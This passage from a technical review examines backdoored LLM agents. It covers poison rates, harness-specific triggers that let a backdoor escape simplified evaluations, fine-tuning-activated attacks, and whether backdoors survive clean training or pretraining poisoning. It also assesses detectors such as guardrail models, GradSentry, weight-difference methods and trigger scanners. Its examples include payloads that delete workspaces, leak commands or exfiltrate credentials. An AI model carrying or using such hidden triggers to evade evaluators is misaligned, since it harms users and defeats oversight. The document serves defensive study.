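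Pallakonda and colleagues also used RL, but to strengthen the backdoor directly. They rewarded the model for issuing the payload once when the trigger was present and penalised it for issuing the payload otherwise. The ASR changed by at most 0.2 points, because SFT had left almost nothing to improve. When they made the 4-billion-parameter model's outputs more random, the FTR was 1.28% after SFT alone and 0.66% after one version of RL, although results varied by about half a point between runs.

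### Unfamiliar repositories

At the lower poison rate, the coding backdoor was much less reliable in the five unfamiliar GitHub repositories than on familiar tasks. The higher rate closed most of this gap. The table shows the ASR (%) in those repositories before the RL stage, excluding runs in which the agent never came across the trigger.

| Payload | 4B, stated rate 25% | 4B, stated rate 50% | 9B, stated rate 25% | 9B, stated rate 50% |
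|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the workspace | 63.4 | 84.4 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| Leak the user's commands | 32.7 | 94.8 | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| Open remote access | 44.3 | 89.7 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

In one repository, the 4B model trained at the lower poison rate carried out none of the three payloads in 20 runs each. At the higher rate, it carried them out in 65% to 100% of runs, depending on the payload. A backdoor that seems harmless in a new setting may therefore work there if the model is trained on more poisoned examples.

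The larger model was not consistently easier or harder to attack. The number and share of poisoned trajectories rose together, so it is unclear which produced the improvement. The tests varied the repository, the task and the trigger's location, but not the trigger itself, so they don't show whether the agent would react to a similar phrase.

### Other harnesses

Syros and colleagues generated their training trajectories in Claude Code, then ran the models in two other coding harnesses without further training. The 4B model's attack success rate was 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in Pi (an open-source harness) and 37.3% in Codex CLI. The 9B model's rates were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%, respectively.

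The difference probably comes from how each harness expects the model to run a command. Claude Code and Pi offer similar tools for this, while Codex CLI expects a differently structured call. With Codex CLI, the model has to express the payload in a form that its poisoned examples never used. The model usually reproduced the payload correctly when it issued it, so the harness mainly affected whether the backdoor fired.

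The averages hide large differences. In Pi, the 4B model carried out the payload in 85% to 95% of runs in four repositories and in none in the fifth. In Codex CLI, its ASR ranged from 0% to 90%. The Claude Code figures also differ from the main results, in which the 9B model's ASR was 84.1% and 89.0% for the two payloads that run alongside a task. If this is because the figures come from separate test runs, differences of several points between harnesses mean little, but the drop in Codex CLI is much larger.

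An attacker can also limit a backdoor to one harness. In another experiment, Syros and colleagues trained the models to react to the trigger only if the harness offered a particular tool. In Claude Code with the tool available, the ASR was 62.8% for the 4B model and 95.0% for the 9B model. The ASR was zero in Claude Code without the tool and in Pi. The 9B model had more false triggers, with FTRs between 1% and 5% across the three conditions.

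An evaluator who tests a model in a simplified harness, with most of its tools removed, could miss a backdoor that would fire in normal use, even if they knew the trigger phrase. The attacker can restrict the backdoor to normal use through the training examples, without a special loss function, although this would be hard without control of the whole dataset.

### The role of written reasoning

In the main experiments, the poisoned trajectories included written reasoning in which the agent acknowledged the trigger and the payload. Syros and colleagues removed this reasoning from the training data for the command-leaking payload at the higher poison rate and kept everything else the same. In the unfamiliar repositories, the attack success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B model.

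On familiar tasks, the 4B model's ASR also fell, from 85.9% to 1.6%, while the 9B model kept an ASR of 60.9%. The 9B model had therefore learned some connection between the trigger and the payload, but it did not carry over to new repositories. Writing the connection out may help a model apply it in settings unlike its training data.

The backdoor that transferred best was also one that the agent described in its reasoning, which helps a defender who can read that reasoning. But it would be risky to assume that a model has no backdoor because its reasoning doesn't mention one. Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely innocent. Pallakonda and colleagues got an attack success rate of 99.6% from a model of the same size without adding any acknowledgement to their examples. They changed only the date and inserted the extra tool call.

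Their setting was easier in some ways, since the test requests resembled the training data and the trigger was always in the system message instead of somewhere in a repository. Written acknowledgement may therefore be needed only for long, varied tasks or in one training setup.

### Misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning

An evaluator who knew the full trigger for any of the agent backdoors described so far could set off the payload in the published checkpoint. That would not work on FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors), the attack mentioned earlier from *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025), because the user's own finetuning acts as the trigger, even if the data is harmless.

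FAB minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The first keeps the published model's outputs normal. The second simulates a user's fine-tuning and measures how far the resulting copy is from misbehaving as the attacker wants. The third, a noise loss, measures the same distance after random changes to the weights, so that the attack depends less on exactly how the user trains the model. Simulating fine-tuning lets the attacker optimise how the weights will respond to later training, whereas ordinary SFT optimises only the model's current behaviour.

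In one experiment, the attacker wanted the model to mention a company's name in its answers. The table shows how often two small models did so, in percent, before and after fine-tuning on four public datasets.

| User's fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Programming | 11.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 65.3 |
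| Medical questions | 48.3 | 43.8 |

Ordinary versions of the two models mentioned the company in at most 0.1% of answers after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca did not activate the advertising in either attacked model. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that Alpaca trains the model to give plain answers to the kind of question where the advertisement should appear.

The failure may come partly from the use of Alpaca to simulate the user's fine-tuning, and not only from what Alpaca teaches. When the researchers used other datasets for the simulation, the attack was again weakest when the user trained on the same dataset as the simulation.

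The method did better at removing safety training. Before fine-tuning, an attacked Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, compared with 4.4% for the ordinary version. Afterwards, it complied with between 55.5% and 94.7%, depending on the dataset, and this time the attack worked with Alpaca too. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the ordinary model's compliance, but only to between 11.0% and 42.7%. The third goal was to make the model refuse harmless requests, but it refused about 25% at most, and the attack mostly failed outside mathematics.

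The attacked models lost some of their ability. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, fell from 56.7 to 42.7. Someone comparing checkpoints for programming would probably pass over this one, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe the models as staying close to their baselines.

The paper also describes the attack as robust to LoRA, but its figures don't support this well. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the advertising rate after fine-tuning on medical data was 43.6% if the user trained all the weights and 8.8% with LoRA. After fine-tuning on programming data, the rates were 12.7% and 0.2%. Many people who fine-tune open models use LoRA to save memory, so the attack could fail for a large share of its intended victims.

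Gloaguen and colleagues stopped at models with 3 billion parameters because simulating a user's fine-tuning at every step makes the attack compute-intensive to train. None of their three scenarios involves an agent or a tool call. Inserting a company name counts as a success wherever it appears in the answer, but an agent's payload has to be a valid call with the right arguments. It is unknown whether behaviour this precise could stay dormant until someone else fine-tunes the model and then work correctly.

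### What control of the method bought

The table separates the benefits of controlling the training method from those of choosing the SFT data.

| Study | Control beyond the SFT data | What it bought |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Choice of LoRA variant | ASR of 100% instead of 35% in one task with the least poison |
| Zhang and Pei | Nothing shown to matter in training | No separate benefit measured |
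| Pallakonda and colleagues | Reward for the payload | At most 0.2 points of ASR |
| Syros and colleagues | RL on ordinary tasks | Better scores for the 4B model, almost none for the 9B model |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Loss that simulates a user's fine-tuning | Misbehaviour absent from the published model |

A data supplier can already plant a reliable agent backdoor, and in the agent studies here, SFT on poisoned examples also accounted for nearly all of the attacks' effect. RL helped hide the damage in one model, but it was not the source of the danger in either model. Someone who supplied the entire dataset could also use most of what made the coding attack effective in new repositories, including the high poison rate, the matching clean examples and the written acknowledgements.

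Controlling the training method may be more useful for making a backdoor last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that a backdoor built for persistence kept an attack success rate of 74% after clean supervised fine-tuning, compared with 20% for a basic backdoor. FAB instead uses the later training to start the misbehaviour, but this has so far been shown only in small text models.

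A publisher can also train a model several times and release the version whose backdoor works best. Pallakonda and colleagues trained the same model four times on the same mix of poisoned and clean data and got attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, although the training losses were almost identical. An attacker who only supplies data has to accept the result of the developer's training run, and usually can't measure it before the agent is in use.

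## Whether a backdoor survives later training

A developer who downloads a checkpoint usually trains it further before deploying it, and may expect clean training to remove anything harmful in the weights. Experiments on agents have had mixed results. After clean fine-tuning, one group's web agent still carried out the payload every time, while another group's coding agents lost most of their backdoor.

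### The missing training signal

If no clean SFT example contains the trigger, a backdoored model and a clean model that behave identically on those examples have the same loss, so minimising the loss doesn't favour the clean one. Similarly, during RL on tasks without the trigger, the agent never carries out the payload, so the reward can't discourage it.

This argument rests on an assumption about how the two behaviours share weights. Let L_backdoor be, as before, the model's error in producing the payload when the trigger is present. The gradients G_clean and G_backdoor are the directions in which a small change to the weights raises each loss fastest. One step of clean training with step size η moves the weights by −η · G_clean, which changes L_backdoor by approximately

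−η · (G_backdoor · G_clean)

If the dot product in brackets is zero, clean training does not change the backdoor. If it is negative, L_backdoor rises and the backdoor weakens. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. FAB is an extreme example of this last case, in which harmless fine-tuning starts the misbehaviour.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues measured this dot product, divided by the length of G_backdoor, in three backdoored coding agents. The values were between −0.079 and −0.135, so clean training should at first have weakened all three backdoors. A likely reason is that code containing the trigger looks almost the same as code without it. When the model learns to run ordinary commands after reading code, it probably also becomes more likely to run them when the code contains the trigger.

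The lack of triggered examples can also work against the attacker. Clean data doesn't train the model to produce the payload, so if later training happens to change the weights that the backdoor depends on, nothing restores them. Models lose unrelated skills in the same way, which researchers call forgetting. The argument that the backdoor will survive also fails if the clean data happens to contain the trigger, as it may when the trigger is a common phrase.

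Clean training should work best against a backdoor that also activates without its trigger, because ordinary examples then train the model not to carry out the payload. Two of Zhan and colleagues' experimental models carried out the payload on 99% and 87% of trigger-free inputs, and both stopped responding to the trigger within the first pass through the clean data. Both models also had negative dot products, so activation without the trigger may not fully explain the result.

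### Sleeper Agents

The best-known study of persistence, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), tested chat models. It trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when the prompt gave the next year. It also planted a backdoor triggered by a fixed string.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the backdoor was not reliably removed by supervised safety fine-tuning, RL for helpfulness and harmlessness, or adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Vulnerabilities in the code increased by up to five times when the trigger was present, but without it the models resembled a clean one. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so near matches were less likely to expose the backdoor. The survey *Security Concerns for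 Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model can look safe in evaluation and still be harmful.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their result doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own or that many released models contain backdoors. The result also covers text, not tool calls. For RL, they used a preference model that scored answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, whereas developers often reward an agent for finishing a task. In one configuration, the models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after RL, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a sign of greater ability.

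Later experiments on agents confirm that clean training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, but show that it can remove most of one. The usual summary of *Sleeper Agents* might lead a reader to doubt the second finding.

### Backdoored base models

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a developer's clean fine-tuning would remove a backdoor from a downloaded agent. For τ-Bench, they used three clean datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. Each contained 70 airline conversations, and the rest were general examples of tool calling. For WebArena, they reused the collection of web trajectories they had poisoned earlier, with the malicious samples removed.

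The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. Task success rose at first, so the agents were learning from the training. After LoRA training on τ-Bench with either 500 or 1,000 clean examples, the ASR was 100%. Backdoors also survived clean fine-tuning in the BadAgent experiments.

The starting models were trained with poison rates of 50% on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena, which probably made their backdoors unusually strong. Stronger backdoors survive clean training better. Zhan and colleagues made versions of one backdoored model that differed mainly in how likely they were to produce the payload, then gave them all the same clean training. Afterward, the weakest still had an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. A model that learned its backdoor from 100 poisoned conversations might therefore lose it more easily, but Boisvert and colleagues didn't test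 clean SFT on such a model.

The clean training on τ-Bench was also light. When the researchers trained all the weights, they used a step size one tenth of the one used to install the backdoor. Two passes over 5,000 examples, at 32 per update, gave the model only about 310 updates. The backdoor's survival in the web experiment is a stronger result, because the clean data there closely matched the agent's work and the step size was apparently similar to the one used for poisoning.

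One of the τ-Bench results is puzzling. The researchers tested this attack on airline tasks and included a 3-billion-parameter model. As reported earlier, that model's ASR on airline tasks was only 55% after poisoning at the same rate on retail conversations. If they started from the same model, an ASR above 90% after clean training would mean that this training made the backdoor more reliable. This could happen if the agent became better at using its tools and so encountered the trigger in more tasks, but the researchers don't discuss it.

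### Coding agents that lost most of the backdoor

Zhan and colleagues got a very different result with three Qwen coding models. When the agent read a certain code comment, the backdoor made it send a file of credentials to an outside server. They installed it using equal numbers of triggered and clean examples. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 successful trajectories from software tasks, and finally trained them with RL on 1,600 other software tasks. The table gives the ASR in percent.

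| Model | Before clean training | After clean SFT | After clean RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Each figure comes from 100 partly completed tasks that contain the trigger. An attack counts as successful if the agent's next output is the right tool call, so the figures are emit rates.

The difference from τ-Bench is more likely due to the amount of clean training than to the share of poisoned data, which was about half in both cases. Zhan and colleagues used the same step size for the clean SFT as for installing the backdoor, and made three times as many updates. This doesn't explain why the web agent's backdoor survived training on closely related data. Its trigger was a long passage of prose, which may be easier for a model to keep separate from ordinary input than a short comment.

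The exact percentages are probably not very stable. With an earlier train-test split, the ASR after clean SFT was 40% for the 7B model and 49% for the 3B model. ASR also depended on where the trigger appeared. In the main experiment, the 7B model's ASR was 20% when the trigger appeared at a random point in the task and 2% when it appeared at the first possible point, so an evaluator who tried the trigger only at the start would have concluded that the backdoor was almost gone.

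A different problem with the 30B result is that installing the backdoor cut the number of benchmark tasks the model solved from 101 of 300 to 20. Few developers would choose such a damaged model, and a more careful attacker might produce a backdoor that lasts longer. When Zhan and colleagues designed backdoors to persist, the ASR after clean SFT was 21% for the 3B model and 37% for the 30B model, compared with 74% for the 7B model.

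They also tested whether more clean training would fully remove the backdoor. Another 3,100 updates on the same trajectories lowered the 7B model's ASR only from 20% to 17%, and after 800 more it was 16%. But when they switched to 4,871 new trajectories, the ASR fell to 2%. Perhaps the model had already learned the original data so well that further training on it barely changed the weights. The new trajectories were failed attempts at their tasks, and the researchers did not measure the agent's task success afterwards, so this training may have weakened the backdoor while making the agent worse at its tasks.

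Training on unrelated behaviour can also remove a backdoor. When Huang and colleagues installed a second backdoor in agents that already had one, about 56% of the original backdoors disappeared.

### What RL leaves in place

Boisvert and colleagues tested RL separately, starting from a τ-Bench agent backdoored at a 5% poison rate. They trained it with GRPO on 200 clean retail tasks without the trigger and rewarded it only for completing the task. After three passes through the tasks, the task success rate (TSR) had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the ASR had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The agent got better at its tasks but kept the backdoor, as expected from the argument about missing signal.

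The researchers attribute this to the outcome-based reward, which doesn't penalise a payload that lets the agent finish its task. Their experiment didn't test that explanation, because the trigger never appeared during RL.

Even if the trigger had appeared and the reward had penalised the leak, GRPO might have achieved little at first. With an ASR of 99.7% and eight independent attempts at each task, the chance that all eight leak is

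0.997⁸ ≈ 0.976

Every attempt in those groups would receive the same penalty, so the relative scores would not change. Only about 2.4% of groups would contain a leak-free attempt that training could reinforce.

In Zhan and colleagues' main tests, RL also left the remaining ASR almost unchanged. This is weaker evidence, because the step size for RL was only a hundredth of that for SFT and the agents barely improved. The 7B model's benchmark score rose from 6.7% to 9.0%, and the 30B model's fell slightly. RL that hardly changes how an agent does its ordinary work probably would not change its backdoor much either.

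Sometimes the ASR rose during RL. When the trigger came at the first possible point, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, which could easily be chance with 100 trials. The 7B model's rise from 51% to 70%, with the earlier data split, is harder to attribute to chance. Zhan and colleagues do not identify the cause.

### Backdoors inherited from pretraining

The developers in these experiments all started with a model that someone had backdoored by fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu and colleagues instead studied an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining text. They then built agents from the resulting models using an entirely clean process.

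The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them about using a command line. Next, they used DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, then GRPO on 200 command-line tasks.

The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request. The table shows results for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, averaged over three training runs. The first three numeric columns give Pass@32 (success in at least one of 32 attempts), and all figures are percentages.

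| Trigger and model | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | Per attempt, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, 0.6B | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare string, 4B | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Company path, 0.6B | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Company path, 1.7B | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Company path, 4B | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |

In most cases, clean SFT made the backdoor more visible. For the 4B model with the company path, Pass@32 rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after SFT. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format of an agent's replies. The developer's own training seems to have taught the model the skill it needed to produce the payload. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the models could already produce the payload reliably, and SFT could only weaken it.

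Control models that went through the same process without poison never produced the payload, with or without a trigger, so the poison clearly caused the behaviour. After the clean training, the poisoned models never produced it on a standard command-line test and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free versions of the rare-string tasks.

The company-path tests lack an equally close control, though. Their prompts asked the agent to set up software, and a published example asks it to use a remote setup script, so downloading a script was already a natural response. The researchers excluded such requests for the rare string. In the company-path tests, they didn't try the poisoned models on similar requests with another company's name in the path, so the type of request may account for some of the 92.7%.

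The ASR rose with model size for both triggers. This difference was already present after SFT, and from then to the end of GRPO, models of every size kept at least 92% of their Pass@32 for the company path. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training, but larger models may instead have learned the association better in pretraining or become better at expressing it during SFT.

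The experiments also covered only three model sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence about much larger models. Final Pass@32 for the 1.7B model and the company path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across training runs. Zhan and colleagues studied a different kind of backdoor and found no steady increase with model size.

The attack was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500, or 0.0005% of the text, the 4B model produced the payload for 1.4% of rare-string prompts, but in only 0.07% of individual attempts. With 250, none of the models tested produced it. Souly and colleagues had found that 250 documents were enough to make a model write gibberish, so an agent's payload seems to need more documents, at least if it has to last through clean training.

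These agents were also very simple, answering each request with a single command. After GRPO, the poisoned 4B models matched the reference command exactly in only 11.5% of tests, about the same as the clean model. The experiment shows that a harmful command can survive this process, but it doesn't test a backdoor that must appear partway through a long task.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller student model to imitate a teacher. The student can learn from text that the teacher writes, or from the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, the loss at each step is

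text only: −log p_S(y)

all probabilities: −Σ p_T(v) · log p_S(v)

where y is the token the teacher wrote and the sum runs over every possible token v. The second loss passes on much more information. If the teacher gives the first token of a payload a probability of 0.1%, that token will rarely appear in its text, but the student still learns the 0.1%.

This may explain a result in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026). Backdoors that made a teacher refuse requests passed only weakly to students trained on the teacher's text, and substantially more to students trained on its probabilities. Knowledge of a benchmark passed more easily. When a teacher had been trained on a set of science questions, its students did better on those questions even if they had learned only from number sequences the teacher wrote.

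*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing backdoors don't reliably transfer from a teacher model to its student, even when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Backdoors designed to transfer reached an attack success rate (ASR) of up to about 60% in the student. Neither study tested agents, so these figures are weak evidence about tool calls.

Agent developers often distil through text, by training a student on a teacher's trajectories. A backdoored teacher would be a serious problem if the trigger appeared during data collection, because the trajectories would then contain both the trigger and the payload. Suppose the backdoor always fires and the trigger appears in one of every 1,000 tasks. A collection of 100,000 trajectories would then contain 100 poisoned ones, which was enough to implant a backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' much smaller τ-Bench dataset.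 The trigger could easily appear that often if it were a common phrase, but a secret string probably wouldn't appear at all.

### Merging and quantization

In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues include survival through model merging and adapter replacement in their definition of a persistent backdoor. Boisvert, Zhan, Hu and their colleagues did not test either of these, or quantization, in their experiments on later training, so for agents we have only general reasoning about their effects.

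Replacing a LoRA adapter removes a backdoor stored in the adapter and may leave one stored in the base model. Merging an adapter into its base model barely changes the model's outputs, so the backdoor should survive. Averaging two fine-tuned models is less predictable. If they share the base weights W₀ and fine-tuning changed those weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the average is

W₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

A backdoor in the first model keeps only half of its weight change. Its attack success rate (ASR) won't necessarily fall by half, though, because small changes in training can make a backdoor work almost every time or hardly at all.

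Quantization rounds all the weights, including those used for ordinary work. If the quantized agent still does its job well, a strong backdoor will probably still work, while one with an attack success rate of 20% could become either more or less reliable. Results from one model may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues tested attacks on language models and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size.

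## Detecting and removing backdoors

Developers who suspect a backdoor usually know neither its trigger nor its payload, and ordinary clean training removes only some backdoors. If they have the training data, they can screen it before fine-tuning. If they have only a checkpoint, they have to examine its weights, monitor the agent as it runs, or train the model further. Researchers report some success with all four approaches, but several of the best results come from text models doing simpler tasks than agents do.

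### Screening trajectories with guardrail models

A guardrail model is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them over their poisoned training sets to see whether a careful developer would have caught the attack. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of poisoned samples the guardrail flagged, then the percentage of clean samples it flagged. In the "direct" columns, the attacker wrote the poisoned samples. In the "environment" columns, a teacher model produced them after reading injected instructions.

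| Guardrail | Web, direct | Web, environment | τ-Bench, direct | τ-Bench, environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.19 / 0.62 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46 / 9.32 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

The only useful result came from AprielGuard on the environment-poisoned web data, where it flagged 69.3% of the poisoned samples and none of the clean ones. The injected instructions are visible in these poisoned samples. The directly poisoned web samples contain only a harmless-looking trigger, and AprielGuard flagged 3.19% of them. It was therefore probably detecting prompt injections rather than backdoors, which still makes it worth running on trajectories from the open web.

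It is unclear whether this filter would have prevented the backdoor. Of the 1,242 poisoned samples, it would leave

1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 381

The paper gives 372, a difference too small to matter. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is still plenty, because 225 samples had some effect in their direct-poisoning experiment. But 225 was the smallest number with any effect, and the near-perfect attack needed 454. Those figures also come from a different model and trigger. The researchers didn't retrain the agent on the filtered data, so the filter could have weakened the backdoor considerably or hardly at all.

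On τ-Bench, GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged more poisoned conversations than any other guardrail, but it also flagged half of the clean ones. Customer-service conversations contain many addresses and card details, which triggered the guardrail. Boisvert and colleagues calculate that it would miss 158 of the 200 environment-poisoned conversations, more than the 100 that were enough for their direct attack.

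That calculation may be too pessimistic, because the 20.8% counts only cases where the guardrail flagged the turn containing the injected text. A developer who discarded every flagged conversation would also remove poisoned ones flagged for the wrong reason, bringing the total removed to perhaps half of the poisoned conversations. About 100 poisoned conversations would remain, but half of the clean data would be gone too, so the poisoned share would be roughly unchanged.

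The researchers suggest that the injected text jailbroke Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, whose detection rates on web data fell to zero. But each had flagged less than 1% of the directly poisoned samples, so their detection rates had little room to fall. The researchers' broader explanation is more convincing. A guardrail that judges an action alone can't tell whether it is malicious, because that depends on the user's goal and on what happened earlier. For example, a customer may have asked the agent to send their record to another company's server.

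A developer with the whole dataset can look for patterns that no single sample shows. For example, if the agent sends data to the same unfamiliar address in 100 conversations, counting destinations would bring that address to the top of the list. This seems worth trying before more elaborate methods, although it would only help with payloads that share something easy to count.

### Screening by gradients

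In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine how a training example would change the model and ignore the example's content. They reason that training on a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while training on a poisoned one must also link the trigger to the payload, so the poisoned example's gradient should spread over more directions.

For each example, the method computes the gradient of the loss for the model's output layer, the final matrix that turns internal states into word probabilities. It keeps one eighth of the rows and columns and finds the 16 largest singular values σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure how much of the gradient lies along each of its main directions. It then divides each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and calculates a normalised entropy:

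H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

H is close to 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equal. With four directions and log 4 in the denominator, H would be about 0.12 for shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and about 0.92 for shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The program plots the scores of the whole dataset, looks for a low point between two peaks, and discards the examples above it. If there is none, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

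Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, using Llama-2-7B and a poison rate of 10%. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 50% and 99.5%. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the models trained on the remaining data had an ASR of zero.

It also discarded clean data, particularly on one dataset, WebQA, where its F1 score was between 70% and 73%. F1 combines recall (the share of poisoned examples found) with precision (the share of removed examples that were really poisoned). When recall is 100%,

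precision = F1 / (2 − F1)

so between 54% and 58% of the examples it removed from WebQA were poisoned. At a poison rate of 10%, this means it threw away 8% to 10% of the clean examples, which most developers could probably afford.

An imperfect filter could be good enough, although Zhao and colleagues stress that a few missed examples could preserve a backdoor. In their own comparison, an older method, GraCeFul, missed about a tenth of the poisoned WebQA examples, and the ASR was still zero. Agent backdoors have also needed dozens or hundreds of poisoned trajectories, so a few missed ones may not be enough.

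A bigger doubt is whether GradSentry would work on trajectories at all. The gradient it examines is a sum with one term for each token,

Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

where pₜ is the model's prediction, eₜ marks the correct token and hₜ is the model's internal state. Each term contributes only one direction. If the loss covers only the answer, a two-token answer has at most two nonzero singular values and can score no higher than log 2 / log 16 = 0.25. Answers in these datasets are often very short, and in every attack the poisoned answer also contained a fixed phrase directing the reader to a malicious link. The method may therefore have been detecting longer answers as well as backdoors.

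Clean and poisoned agent trajectories might both score high because either can contain thousands of tokens. One malicious tool call would also add little to the sum. Scoring each action separately might avoid this. Zhao and colleagues tested neither version on agent data, and their reported processing time of 20 to 50 milliseconds per example would increase with longer inputs.

### Comparing the weights with the original model

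Watch the Weights, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan, requires the fine-tuned checkpoint and the base model it came from, but no training data. It subtracts one set of weights from the other,

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

and extracts the main directions of the difference. It then runs the model on data that the defender trusts and records how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with those directions. In use, it flags any task for which the alignment falls outside the recorded range. A trigger should stand out because it activates something that fine-tuning added and that ordinary tasks leave idle.

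Boisvert and colleagues tested the method on their backdoored base models. It flagged 100% of the triggered tasks on both benchmarks, but also 97% of the clean tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. The perfect detection rate is no evidence that the method detected the backdoor, since flagging every task would give the same rate.

Suppose that one task in 1,000 contains the trigger. Among 100,000 tasks, 100 are triggered and 99,900 are clean, and a detector with the τ-Bench error rates would flag all 100 triggered tasks and 0.97 × 99,900 ≈ 96,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

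100 / (100 + 96,900) ≈ 0.1%

An analyst would do about as well picking tasks at random as using the detector. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 97% to about 0.1% for even half of the alarms to be correct.

Boisvert and colleagues blame the calibration data for the false alarms, which is plausible for τ-Bench. They calibrated the method on 1,000 samples from the clean fine-tuning data, in which airline conversations made up at most 7%. They then tested it only on airline tasks, which looked unusual compared with the calibration data.

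Poor calibration data is a weaker explanation for the failure on WebArena, where the calibration set was 10,000 trajectories that another project had collected in the same web environment. The false-alarm rate there was even higher. Differences between the two collections could still be responsible, but so could the method itself, because ΔW contains everything the agent learned in fine-tuning, including how to navigate websites. A test with calibration data drawn from the deployed agent's own clean tasks would distinguish between these explanations. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the failure the poor calibration caused.

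### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who could recover the trigger from the weights could measure the ASR directly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner that attempts this for open-weight models. According to Microsoft's description, as reported in MalwareTips' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, the scanner gets the model to output text it has memorised, picks out promising fragments, and scores each by how far it produces the signs of a trigger. It then returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

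The first step relies on models memorising some of their poisoned training data. The other signs include unusual patterns of attention (how the model weighs different parts of its input) and a tendency for partial or altered triggers to work. The scanner needs no further training or prior knowledge of the trigger. Particle News' *Microsoft releases scanner to detect backdoored open weight LLMs* reports that the tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, a range that covers most agents in the backdoor experiments.

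Microsoft claims that the scanner has a low false-positive rate (The Hacker News, 2026). The exact rate matters a great deal because backdoored checkpoints are presumably rare. If one public checkpoint in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner caught every one, a false-positive rate of 1% would still make about ten of every eleven alarms false. AI News notes that the scanner detects backdoors but doesn't remove them, so the main response to an alarm is to discard the model. That is tolerable when a similar model is available, but harder for a developer who has already built on the checkpoint.

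The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed piece of text and the payload is always the same. Some agent backdoors fit this description, such as one that makes the agent run a particular command when it sees a rare string. Others don't, because they respond to a date or a combination of topics, or leak whatever customer data the agent has at hand.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a difficult kind of backdoor, one triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional series. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text mentioned the series but lacked the obsessive tone, so it would not have activated the backdoor.

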